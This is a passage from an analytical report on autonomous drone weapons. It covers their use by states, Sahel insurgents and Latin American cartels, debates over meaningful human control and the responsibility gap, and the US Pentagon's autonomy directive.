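O'Neill wrote mainly about the risks to Western armed forces, so "impact" largely means impact on them. A home-made weapon that has little effect on an army could still be devastating in a crowd, and O'Neill acknowledges the possibility of assassinations and isolated atrocities. The literature review ended in April 2023, before most of the developments in Ukraine.

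O'Neill argues that to spread, a weapon must be available and also give users an "adoption advantage", meaning that it does a job better, more cheaply or more easily than what they already have. A group that is losing to a stronger army has more reason to experiment with home-made autonomous drones than an army with good artillery, which may gain little from them. The group also has no procurement office to slow it down.

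### States that build and states that buy

The major powers can build weapons of all three classes. Boutique systems cost billions of dollars, and O'Neill expected truly autonomous ones to take about another decade unless something like a major war sped up their development. But the best evidence of a camera-guided weapon built to select its own targets comes from Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone that volunteers first made in garages. Russia has in effect fielded a minimum viable product, so this class isn't limited to weaker actors.

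Smaller states can buy weapons with autonomous functions. The Harpy, which seeks out radars, is in service with Azerbaijan, India, South Korea and Turkey, among others. China's Ziyan reportedly sold the United Arab Emirates its Blowfish A2 drone, which can search for and identify targets itself. O'Neill could not establish how much the operator decides, although the operator can apparently halt a mission. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports that both major and minor powers are developing AI-enabled weapons, and that many of these weapons are already deployed. Its example is an Estonian ground vehicle used in Ukraine, which navigates by itself but only "potentially" handles targeting.

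Many drone purchases add no autonomy in targeting. *Russian-Made Shahed-136 Drones Hit Africa's Sahel Conflict* (Diarra, 2026) reports that Mali's army used Shahed-136-type drones, an Iranian design, in strikes in July 2026. A standard Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew entered before launch, so people choose the target, though not always well. *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026) presents evidence against the Malian government's claim that its drone strikes are precise and hit only terrorists.

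### Armed groups

State-backed groups were the first to use drones effectively. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* names Hezbollah and Hamas as the pioneers and attributes their lead to having more money and technical expertise than other groups.

In 2016, while Islamic State held the Iraqi city of Mosul, its fighters used commercial drones to coordinate attacks with vehicle bombs and mortars. O'Neill also repeats an unconfirmed report that the group sent 70 armed drones against Iraqi forces almost simultaneously that December and halted their operations. Even if the number is right, people flew the drones, and Islamic State was then governing a large city and had once claimed 31,500 fighters.

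The best recent figures come from the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, published counts from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that monitors political violence. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, carried out its first drone attack in September 2023, dropping two bombs on a rival militia. Neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks, about five a month. JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in Mali, had together carried out 235 across four countries.

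JNIM now uses drones in its ordinary ground operations. Noude (2026), in *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones*, describes an ambush near the Malian town of Niono on 28 September 2026 that began with drone strikes, followed by a ground assault. At least four Russians died. Islamic State's affiliates in the region are less advanced, although UN experts say Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to help them.

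None of these accounts shows a drone choosing its own target. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe drones of this kind as flown by remote pilots, although they also write that a quadcopter "locks on" to a Russian vehicle, which might suggest terminal guidance. JISS (2025), the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security, treats AI-enabled targeting by terrorist groups as a future risk. The Kargu-2 in Libya comes closest to an exception, but the side that had it was fighting for the UN-recognised government, and nobody has shown that the drone selected anyone it killed. Few investigators examine wreckage in the Sahara, so a first case there might go unnoticed for some time.

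Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that 565 armed groups made at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025. But that count includes national militaries as well as insurgents and criminals, and it does not show how many used autonomous weapons.

### Cartels, gangs and individuals

Criminals in Latin America first used drones to fly contraband into prisons, and later to drop explosives. Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America* cites ACLED's count of about 670 armed-drone events in the region since 2018. More than 72% of them happened between January 2025 and 21 August 2026, or roughly 24 a month, compared with about two a month over the previous seven years. In Mexico, the Sinaloa Cartel and its rival CJNG have set up specialised drone units, according to FIU's *Ilicit Actors Use of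 Drones and Technology*.

Colombia has been hit hardest. ACLED recorded one drone attack there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports that the defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years. Both series show a steep rise, but the exact totals aren't reliable.

Sources differ on how sophisticated these groups have become. The experts Amaya consulted knew of no organised crime group in the region that had used kamikaze drones. War on the Rocks, however, describes the region's criminal networks as important in the development of drone tactics. It reports that the Colombian navy intercepted a smuggling submarine designed to be piloted remotely through a satellite terminal, so a person would still have controlled it. Amaya also mentions "swarm" attacks by one guerrilla army, but each drone in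 a swarm may have its own pilot. None of these reports shows that a criminal group's drone selected its own target.

For individuals, the evidence consists mostly of demonstrations and warnings. In *The ungoverned sky*, a paper for Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil (2026) recommend national counter-drone task forces in response to the threat from domestic extremists, but they explain that threat using the history of terrorist and insurgent organisations.

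O'Neill argues that a hobbyist could build at least the software. The evidence includes people who built cat flaps that stay locked when the cat is carrying prey, one of whom learned to program to do it. But a cat flap's fixed camera films the same cat at the same distance every day, so recognition is far easier than it is from a moving drone. Wenus's people-chasing drone is better evidence, although he is an engineer. There seems to be no public case of an individual attacking anyone with an autonomous drone.

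### What would autonomy make easier?

An attacker with autonomous drones would need fewer trained pilots, and his drones wouldn't depend on a radio link that defenders can jam or trace. He would still need explosives, a supply of drones, people to prepare and move them, and some way to avoid discovery.

How much the first change matters depends on how scarce pilots are. The FLA's spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained the group in a 30-day course in 2023, and that it first used attack drones about ten months later. (Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region.) Replacing pilots might save little more than the month of formal training, or much longer if the group spent a lot of the next ten months practising. Niccola Milnes, a counterterrorism adviser cited in Le Point's *Conflits au Sahel* (2026), estimates that JNIM needed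 at least a year to prepare its April 2026 attack on the town of Sévaré, because the attack required mastery of piloted drones. Autonomy could be more useful to a group that wants to carry out attacks requiring that much skill.

JNIM's first attack failed because the bombs didn't explode, which better targeting software would not have fixed. Explosives expertise also seems scarce among criminals, as Amaya reports that Mexican groups have sought such help from former Colombian soldiers. Making a weapon in quantity is harder still. O'Neill gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 12 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had a trained chemist, but its gas became less pure as production increased.

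According to Milnes, armed groups in the Sahel have serious trouble keeping drones in stock. Heat, sand and failing batteries destroy drones, and the groups struggle to replace those lost in training or battle. Autonomous drones would reduce the need for training flights, but the groups would have to carry out test flights instead.

Large attacks also take organisation. According to HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms*, Ukraine used 117 small quadcopters to attack five Russian airbases in 2025, and the United States estimated that they damaged 20 aircraft, destroying ten. The operation took special forces from a state at war, with more experience of drones than almost anyone. The swarms that worry Russell most, which could cause tens of thousands of casualties, would presumably need far more drones.

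O'Neill thinks armed groups probably could not buy and prepare very large numbers of drones without leaving "a significant footprint" for the authorities to notice. Autonomy lets a plot use fewer pilots, so fewer people might talk, but more drones mean more purchases and more storage. Hiding these preparations is much easier where the state has little presence, as in the areas where JNIM operates, than in a European city with a working police force. The groups best able to assemble large numbers of drones are therefore those that already control territory. They usually have plenty of people too, so they need autonomy less than the tiny group in Russell's argument.

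### Would a piloted drone do just as well?

For most attackers, a piloted drone would probably work about as well as an autonomous one. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* argues that affordable piloted drones already let armed groups carry out precision strikes. O'Neill makes a similar point about artillery. Russian gunners in Ukraine have hit targets within five minutes of a drone finding them, and automation would barely shorten that, because most of the delay comes from loading, aiming and the shell's flight. Even Russell sees little difference between piloted and autonomous drones when only a few are used.

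Attackers also have reasons to prefer a human pilot to autonomy. The groups in Mali filmed their attacks and posted the videos online, but a drone without a link to its operator sends no video back. A cartel usually wants to hit a particular rival, and insurgents with their own fighters nearby need someone who can tell those fighters from the enemy.

War on the Rocks argues, by contrast, that terrorist groups willing to accept imprecise targeting can use less capable, freely available models that no responsible army would trust. O'Neill partly agrees, noting that Islamic State in Mosul faced an enemy with only two types of tank, so its software would have needed little training. But O'Neill writes that outside such limited settings, small states and armed groups probably can't collect the training data. Newer models that need fewer labelled images may have made this less of an obstacle since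 2024, though their poor results on aerial images suggest that it remains one.

Lower standards make autonomy easier for terrorists to achieve but don't give them a reason to want it. Jamming could give them one, as it has given the armies in Ukraine. If governments in the Sahel and Latin America deploy enough jammers, groups there will face the same pressure. They might need only terminal guidance, with which a person still chooses the target. They might also acquire more autonomy than they sought if it becomes standard in the weapons that states sell, lose or hand over. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, terrorists seldom pioneer technologies but often adopt them capably. This record suggests that they will adopt autonomy only after armies have made it cheap and dependable.

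### Are large swarms weapons of mass destruction?

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Kallenborn argues that "armed, fully autonomous drone swarms" are weapons of mass destruction. He means groups of armed drones that move and choose targets by themselves and collaborate towards a shared goal. A thousand drones that each follow their own program wouldn't qualify, because they don't work together.

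He gives two reasons. The first is that an attacker can pass any casualty threshold for mass destruction, whether one thousand or two thousand, by adding drones. He points to Intel's light shows, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018, and writes that the same number carrying bombs could certainly cause mass casualties. The second is that such swarms cannot reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, which he considers true of existing weapons of mass destruction as well. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a summary of his talk at the University of Maryland, compares the swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons.

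One objection to the argument about numbers is that enough rifles or artillery shells would pass any threshold too. Kallenborn replies that many things limit conventional weapons while few limit the size of a swarm. This is true of the software but much less true of the explosives, transport and secrecy that an attacker would need. Intel did not have to hide its drones or get them past anyone's defences. Russell is more careful, saying only that those "able to put together large numbers" could create weapons of mass destruction. He and O'Neill disagree less than they seem to, since O'Neill mainly doubts that armed groups could assemble the numbers.

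How well a swarm can distinguish military from civilian targets depends on where it operates. Kallenborn concedes that warships on the open sea are easier to tell from civilian vessels than soldiers are from civilians on land. A swarm that sank only warships might be very destructive without being indiscriminate, unlike a nuclear weapon used on a city.

Kallenborn also acknowledges problems with the term "weapons of mass destruction". A review he cites found that the US government alone used 20 definitions of it. Critics consider the term vague and open to political abuse, and some prefer to list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by name. Kallenborn defends the broader term partly because a list of existing types can't help anyone decide how to treat a new one, an argument that also appears in War on the Rocks.

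If these swarms were classed as weapons of mass destruction, Kallenborn argues, the treaties that keep such weapons off the seabed and out of orbit would cover them, and governments could have the organisations that track chemical and nuclear weapons track swarms too. Military intervention might also become more acceptable. He writes that an attack on civilians with 10,000 drones might justify intervention, but two drones sent against a military base in an ongoing war probably wouldn't. Two drones could still meet his definition of a swarm, so the distinction depends mostly on the size of the attack. It would be simpler to treat mass destruction as a possible result of a very large attack than as a property of autonomous drones in general, and no armed group has come close to an attack on that scale.

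### Defences and attribution

Many defences against piloted drones work by jamming the radio link or finding the pilot. O'Neill notes that to stop an autonomous drone, defenders have to disable or destroy the aircraft itself, which is harder and often costs more than the drone did.

Governments are spending heavily on counter-drone defences. Colombia announced a $1.68 billion plan in January 2026, according to Diálogo Américas' *Drones*. Amaya reports that Mexico's defence secretary said 165 counter-drone systems along the northern border were achieving good results, though the secretary has an obvious interest in saying so. In September 2026 American forces used a laser for the first time to shoot down drones near the Mexican border, hitting three that allegedly belonged to cartels. A laser works whether or not a drone has a radio link, so it could also work against autonomous drones, but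 three drones is a small test.

Defences like these work better against small attacks than large ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that each drone has a 90% chance of being stopped, independently of the others. An attacker who sends five drones has a 59% chance of getting none through. If he sends 100, ten get through on average. Most places have no such defences. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *From the Editors*, the journalist David Hambling says that no good single solution exists even on the battlefield, and that defence is harder in peacetime, when people are less prepared and the rules may not let them shoot. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by Semafor in September 2026, also see a significant gap between the threat and the response.

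The prospect of being caught deters some attackers more than others. The lack of a radio signal to trace, which worries Russell, matters to a criminal or a government that wants to deny involvement, but much less to JNIM, which claims its attacks. Even without a signal, investigators can still examine parts, purchases and explosives and interview witnesses. Parts alone may not be enough, because a maker's name doesn't identify the buyer, as with the Nvidia computers in Zaporizhzhia.

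Even when the weapons are not autonomous, responsibility for an attack can remain uncertain for years. In September 2019, 25 drones and missiles damaged two Saudi oil facilities. More than four years later, O'Neill wrote only that Iranian forces had reportedly facilitated the attack and had "possibly" launched it. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish where the Sahel's armed groups bought their drones, or which Ukrainians had trained the FLA.

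Determining whether a drone chose its own target is a separate problem, and it is hard even for investigators who have the wreckage. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* predicts that police, export-control and intelligence staff will be responsible for this work. After most drone attacks in the Sahel or rural Colombia, nobody with the necessary skills is likely to reach the wreckage.

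## What would meaningful human control require?

Even if investigators recovered a drone and proved that it had chosen its own target, they would still have to work out who was responsible for the choice. Campaigners, the Red Cross and many governments want weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", so that a person is always responsible. The phrase means roughly that people must understand and influence an attack enough to answer for it. The main disagreement is over whether a person must decide on each attack just before it happens, or whether tight limits set before launch can be enough.

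### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a Ministry of Defence document said that going from a drone that reports possible targets to one that fires on them by itself was "only a small technical step", and considered such a weapon legal if it properly applied the law of armed conflict. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what it meant by control. Somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so requiring "human control" in the loosest sense would not rule out any weapon.

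The group listed three requirements. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the area, the weapon's effects and why any object has been proposed as a target. A person must take a positive step to start the attack. Those people must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to each attack, although one attack may include several targets.

Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that it was no longer clear whether people were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. For example, a commander who can switch a weapon off controls the weapon, but may have no influence over a particular strike.

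A committee of robotics and ethics experts asked for commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort any attack quickly. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) objected that some definitions would outlaw most of the weapons in history. Nobody can call back a thrown rock, and commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult. At least 30 countries also have defensive systems that can fire without a person approving each shot.

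They proposed three less demanding conditions: operators make informed, conscious decisions to use the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have done enough to make the weapon controllable. In their example of inadequate control, a person sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends on machines for information, but he knows what the missile does and can judge whether the shot makes sense.

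Horowitz and Scharre left open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or just a way of obeying the existing ones. If it is a separate requirement, an autonomous weapon could be illegal even if it met every rule on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The vagueness of "meaningful" was partly deliberate. Article 36 (2016) describes the phrase as a way to structure the debate, and accepts that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. The International Committee of the Red Cross was still using the phrase in November 2026, when it urged states to preserve meaningful human control (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

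### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out the most developed theory of the concept in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can stop it from being the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and from this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

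*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. It must also respond correctly if the facts change. If children were near the target, it should detect them and change its behaviour, and if there were none, it should not report any. Getting the right answer by luck isn't enough. The paper gives the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

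*Tracing* means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. They don't have to be making decisions at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash, but is still responsible because they decided to drink before driving.

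Now suppose that a unit sends a drone with no radio link to search a road for ten minutes and attack one model of armoured vehicle. Farm traffic uses the road too. Whether the drone tracks the commander's reasons depends on what might change:

| What is different | Could the drone respond? |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is a tractor | Yes, if the software can tell them apart |
| A family is standing beside the armoured vehicle | Only if the software also looks for bystanders and finds them |
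| The vehicle's crew is surrendering | Probably not |
| The commander learns of a ceasefire after launch | No, because the order to stop can't reach the drone |

At best, the drone tracks the commander's reasons as they stood at launch. That might be enough, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require a system to track its operator's reasons in every circumstance. Their theory leaves open the moral questions of how much tracking is enough and whose reasons count. They also note that changing the surroundings can make tracking easier, as when a city gives self-driving cars their own lanes. A closed military zone does the same for a drone, because the tractor and the family aren't there. On the farm road, the drone would probably fail the tracking condition because detectors perform so badly in dust and poor light.

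The missing radio link matters less for tracing. A commander who has seen the software's test results, knows that it is unreliable at dusk and expects to take the blame for a mistake satisfies the tracing condition at launch. Tracing fails when the people who understand the software are not the ones who feel responsible for its use. The programmers may know the software's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that role but overestimate the software.

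Weapons built from civilian parts make this split more likely. Someone who trained a detector to count shop stock doesn't know it is now in a drone, and the armed group that downloaded it may never have measured its errors.

Under the theory, a weapon is also under meaningful human control when a commander knows it can't obey the law and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, because the commander understands the weapon and it does what the commander wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this uncomfortable consequence. The quadcopters that reportedly attacked whatever they found near Chasiv Yar might meet this standard. Meaningful human control makes somebody answerable for an attack but doesn't make the attack lawful, so it can't replace the rules that protect civilians.

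### Deciding before launch or just before the strike

Several scholars, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Another scholar, Mark Roorda, argues instead that NATO's targeting procedures, if commanders follow them properly, keep an autonomous weapon under control even when nobody takes part in the final stage. Commanders would then use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend.

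A drone with no radio link can meet Asaro's standard only if it is launched soon enough before the attack. Otherwise, human control depends entirely on limits set in advance, most importantly limits on target type, area, duration and number of attacks. The ICRC (2026) would limit target types to objects that are military by nature. The other three limits keep the commander's information from going out of date.

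Article 36 argues that, in surroundings of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer time means less predictability and so less control. A large patch of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small patch of land. In a hypothetical example, a commander checks a stretch of road, sees no civilians and launches. Civilian vehicles enter that stretch at random, 12 an hour on average. The chance that at least one has entered is 18% after one minute, 63% after five and nearly 100% after an hour. Adding a second road with the same traffic raises the five-minute figure to 86%.

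The commander's check would keep much of its value if the drone could search for only one minute, but almost none if it could search for an hour. However, a one-minute limit would make the drone of little use for finding hidden targets, which is partly why armies want autonomy.

Limiting the number of attacks can stop a fault from being repeated across many drones. A one-way drone can strike only once, but its crew may launch a hundred with the same program. If the crew sent ten and inspected the results before deciding about the next ten, they would discover a serious fault before the other 90 had repeated it. Horowitz and Scharre similarly warn that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could attack a large number of wrong targets.

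#### How much can one attack include?

Under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the duties of proportionality and precautions fall on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, who must also cancel or suspend it in certain circumstances. The advocacy group Article 36 reads these as duties that people must carry out for every attack. On this reading, a machine can't go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, although the law makes it hard to count separate attacks.

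An attack can include several strikes, though, and the group worries that autonomy will broaden what counts as one attack. Ten drones sent over one field for ten minutes could reasonably count as one. But if a commander could describe a week of strikes across a province as one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover them all. There is no agreed point at which a larger operation becomes several attacks, so a rule that requires control over "each attack" also needs limits on area and time.

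For weapons that operate for longer, Article 36 thinks people may also need some way to intervene. Horowitz and Scharre don't accept this as a general requirement. They consider some weapons that nobody can recall to be under effective control, because trained operators know how the weapons behave and where not to use them. This reasoning is convincing for a missile that flies for a minute towards a target someone has chosen. It is less so for a drone that spends an hour looking for a target, because an operator who knows how the drone behaves may still not know who has arrived on the road since launch.

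### Three seconds per decision

Even when a person must approve each attack, they may not have time to exercise real control. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target once a minute, the operator has three seconds on average for each decision. In that time the operator has to recognise the object in the picture, check for civilians and approve or reject the target. If the proposals arrive at random times, there is about a 60% chance that another will arrive before the three seconds are up.

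If a careful check takes 30 seconds, the operator can examine only two of the 20 proposals that arrive each minute. If the drones must wait for approval, they keep circling and the army loses targets. If they attack unless the operator objects, 90% of the attacks go ahead unchecked. To examine every proposal, the unit would need ten operators for its 20 drones, which would remove much of the labour saving that made autonomy attractive.

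The result depends heavily on how often the drones find a possible target. If each drone proposed one target an hour, the operator would have three minutes per decision, which is enough for a real check. If the drones were one-way weapons, the pace would slow after the first minute, because each drone leaves the queue once its strike is approved. But commanders send drones in large numbers when they expect many targets, so the operator is likely to be busiest in the most important attacks.

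An operator who can't keep up may start approving every request. If the software is right 95% of the time, these approvals will be too, so most of the feedback will suggest that approving everything works. But at 20 requests a minute, an average of one mistake a minute will get through. The unit can still truthfully report that a human approved every strike, even though the operator is only responding to prompts without judging the targets.

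Studies going back to the 1990s suggest that people who monitor an automated system, rather than making the decisions themselves, can become less aware of what is happening and find it harder to step in. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which cites these studies, adds that time pressure and complexity could make military oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite other work suggesting that people who depend on computers for decisions may also feel less responsible for the consequences.

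During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft and killed their crews. Horowitz and Scharre cite an army study of how people work with the system's automation, and treat the shootdowns as an example of machine error for which nobody may be held responsible.

This evidence is suggestive rather than precise. Much of the research predates today's image-recognition software, and two lost aircraft are too few to estimate a rate of overreliance. To measure it for armed drones, an army could use a simulator to insert known mistakes among the software's proposals and count how many of them the operators approve, first with three seconds per decision and then with 30. It would also need to vary how often the software was wrong, because operators who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

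Even with three minutes to decide, an operator sees only what the drone's camera shows and may not know why the software proposed a target. Article 36's demand for information is separate from its demand for action, so an operator who approves a target slowly and carefully, but on misleading information, meets only the demand for action.

### Who is responsible when nobody chose the victim?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could leave nobody who can fairly be blamed for a wrongful death, a problem other writers call the responsibility gap. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes make mistakes, and they can't foresee what it will do in every battle. The commander ordered its use but didn't choose the victim and couldn't predict who it would be. The machine selected the target, but punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow held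 that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so armies shouldn't use weapons that leave nobody responsible.

The usual reply is that commanders remain liable under existing law because they decide to use the weapon. Roorda argues that if the commander followed the proper procedures, the weapon should act as intended, and if the commander used it where those procedures would have forbidden it, the blame goes back to that decision. States also reject the idea that a machine could take the blame. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots notes in *Box V* (2026) that under the Geneva draft, responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

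This reply works well when a commander is reckless. Someone who releases drones over a busy market to attack "vehicles" can't escape blame by saying the software chose which ones. It also covers much of the Zaporizhzhia case. People sent that drone to a gas station in a city, and a court could assess that decision without establishing which tank the software would have picked.

Criminal liability works less well when a careful commander misjudges a complicated system, because it usually requires knowledge or intention, unlike some forms of civil liability. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would need to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, whether anyone could switch it off in time and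 how well its operators are trained. Commanders ordered to understand all this may still fail to. Punishing one who made a reasonable attempt would look unfair, and a court might well acquit.

The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Sparrow's argument suggests, but it still exists. Better testing and training would shrink it, because a commander who has seen a weapon's error rates can't later claim ignorance. In practice, proving who launched the drone may be harder.

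Governments have long agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that this is "exactly where the international consensus stops". States that share the principle can still disagree about what a responsible person must know or be able to do.

### What the public thinks

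Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan, in January 2026. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. In every country, they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Support fell as uses became more automated, and it fell more at the last step, from suggesting attacks to carrying them out alone, than at the equivalent step for non-lethal uses.

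The autonomous system was the least popular, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper also gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would put even Britain above it.) People who thought that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less favourable to the autonomous system, but people's views on how beneficial AI is in general predicted their answers much better. Those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The survey can't show why, although some people may think their own army can't do without a dangerous technology.

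The survey question probably raised support for the autonomous system by describing it as defensive. Jungherr and colleagues expect stronger opposition to an offensive weapon. The question also didn't mention limits on area, time or targets, so the results can't show whether people would accept control set in advance. The sample left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of drone warfare.

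### "Appropriate" judgment and "context-appropriate" control

American policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify when that judgment must take place. A commander exercises judgment by deciding that a class of vehicles is a lawful target and that a particular weapon is suitable for attacking it, even if nobody ever sees the vehicle that the drone hits. The phrase also does not require anyone to be able to stop the drone afterwards. The policy does add practical safeguards, which Horowitz and Scharre list as realistic testing, operator training, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, protection against tampering and limits on how long a system operates.

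The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the Geneva draft of that December, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" matters because a person can judge something without being able to affect it. It suggests that the judgement has to shape what the weapon does, by limiting it beforehand or by stopping it later. A drone launched with no boundary or time limit might satisfy the American phrase, which mentions only judgement, if that phrase is read without its safeguards, but it would have trouble satisfying the Geneva one.

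Neither phrase requires a person to approve every target, and both could permit a drone with no radio link in a closed military zone. Someone must also decide how much human involvement is "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" in a given situation. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated its understanding that the references to control don't require constant direct human control. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods.

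The Geneva wording had been stronger. A November 2024 version included a ban on using autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Before the group adopted its report in September 2026, the wording changed again to "control and human judgment", where "human" describes only the judgment. Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript.

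In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. That standard would depend on the commander's attitude rather than on their understanding of the weapon or influence over it. A commander who sincerely overestimates what a drone can recognise may act in good faith and with care and still fail the tracing condition.

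## What do governments' own rules allow?

In practice, human control depends on the rules armies set for buying and using weapons, whatever wording diplomats agree on. The United States has published some of the most detailed rules. They allow any kind of autonomous weapon that senior officials approve, and exempt some kinds from that approval. Other military powers have mostly published general statements, which are harder to compare with what their forces do.

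### What the Pentagon reviews

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Its main safeguard is the senior review, in which three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before troops receive it. (The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second.)

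The first review covers the design and the test plans. The design must leave room for human judgment and account for risks to anyone who isn't a target. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or get further input from an operator. In the second review, officials look at test results, operator training and a completed legal review, and check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves unexpectedly.

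Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on its purpose as well as its autonomy, as some hypothetical drones show:

| Drone | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot marks a truck and software steers the last stretch | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software searches a road for any truck of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same, but a supervisor can stop the attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
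| An interceptor protects a staffed base from a drone swarm, and a supervisor can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

The interceptor is exempt because it defends against an attack that may come too fast, or with too many drones, for people to approve each shot. This exemption covers only weapons that target equipment, so a weapon that selects people always needs senior review. Similar exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The directive doesn't apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones. Weapons exempt only from senior review must still go through testing and legal review.

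The Pentagon's directive bans no class of autonomous weapon and doesn't require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version didn't require one either and never used the phrase. The Pentagon could therefore field an autonomous drone that targets people, a type of weapon the Red Cross wants to prohibit, if the drone was lawful and the reviewers approved it. The reviewers' task is to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive sets no figure for an acceptable risk.

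#### Intended use and actual ability

The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do, whereas the UN wording depends on what it can do. For example, Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, as able to carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The Pentagon could class such a drone as semi-autonomous if it had no mode intended for autonomous attack. If it had one, even alongside a semi-autonomous mode, the drone would need review unless an exemption applied.

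Just Security also describes a case the directive doesn't clearly settle. A commander sends a swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. The commander selected the formation, so the attack began as semi-autonomous. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose.

The 2012 version also required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select new targets after losing its radio link. The 2023 version drops that sentence. This may make little difference, because a drone designed to select new targets after losing contact would count as autonomous anyway.

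### Has anyone used the review?

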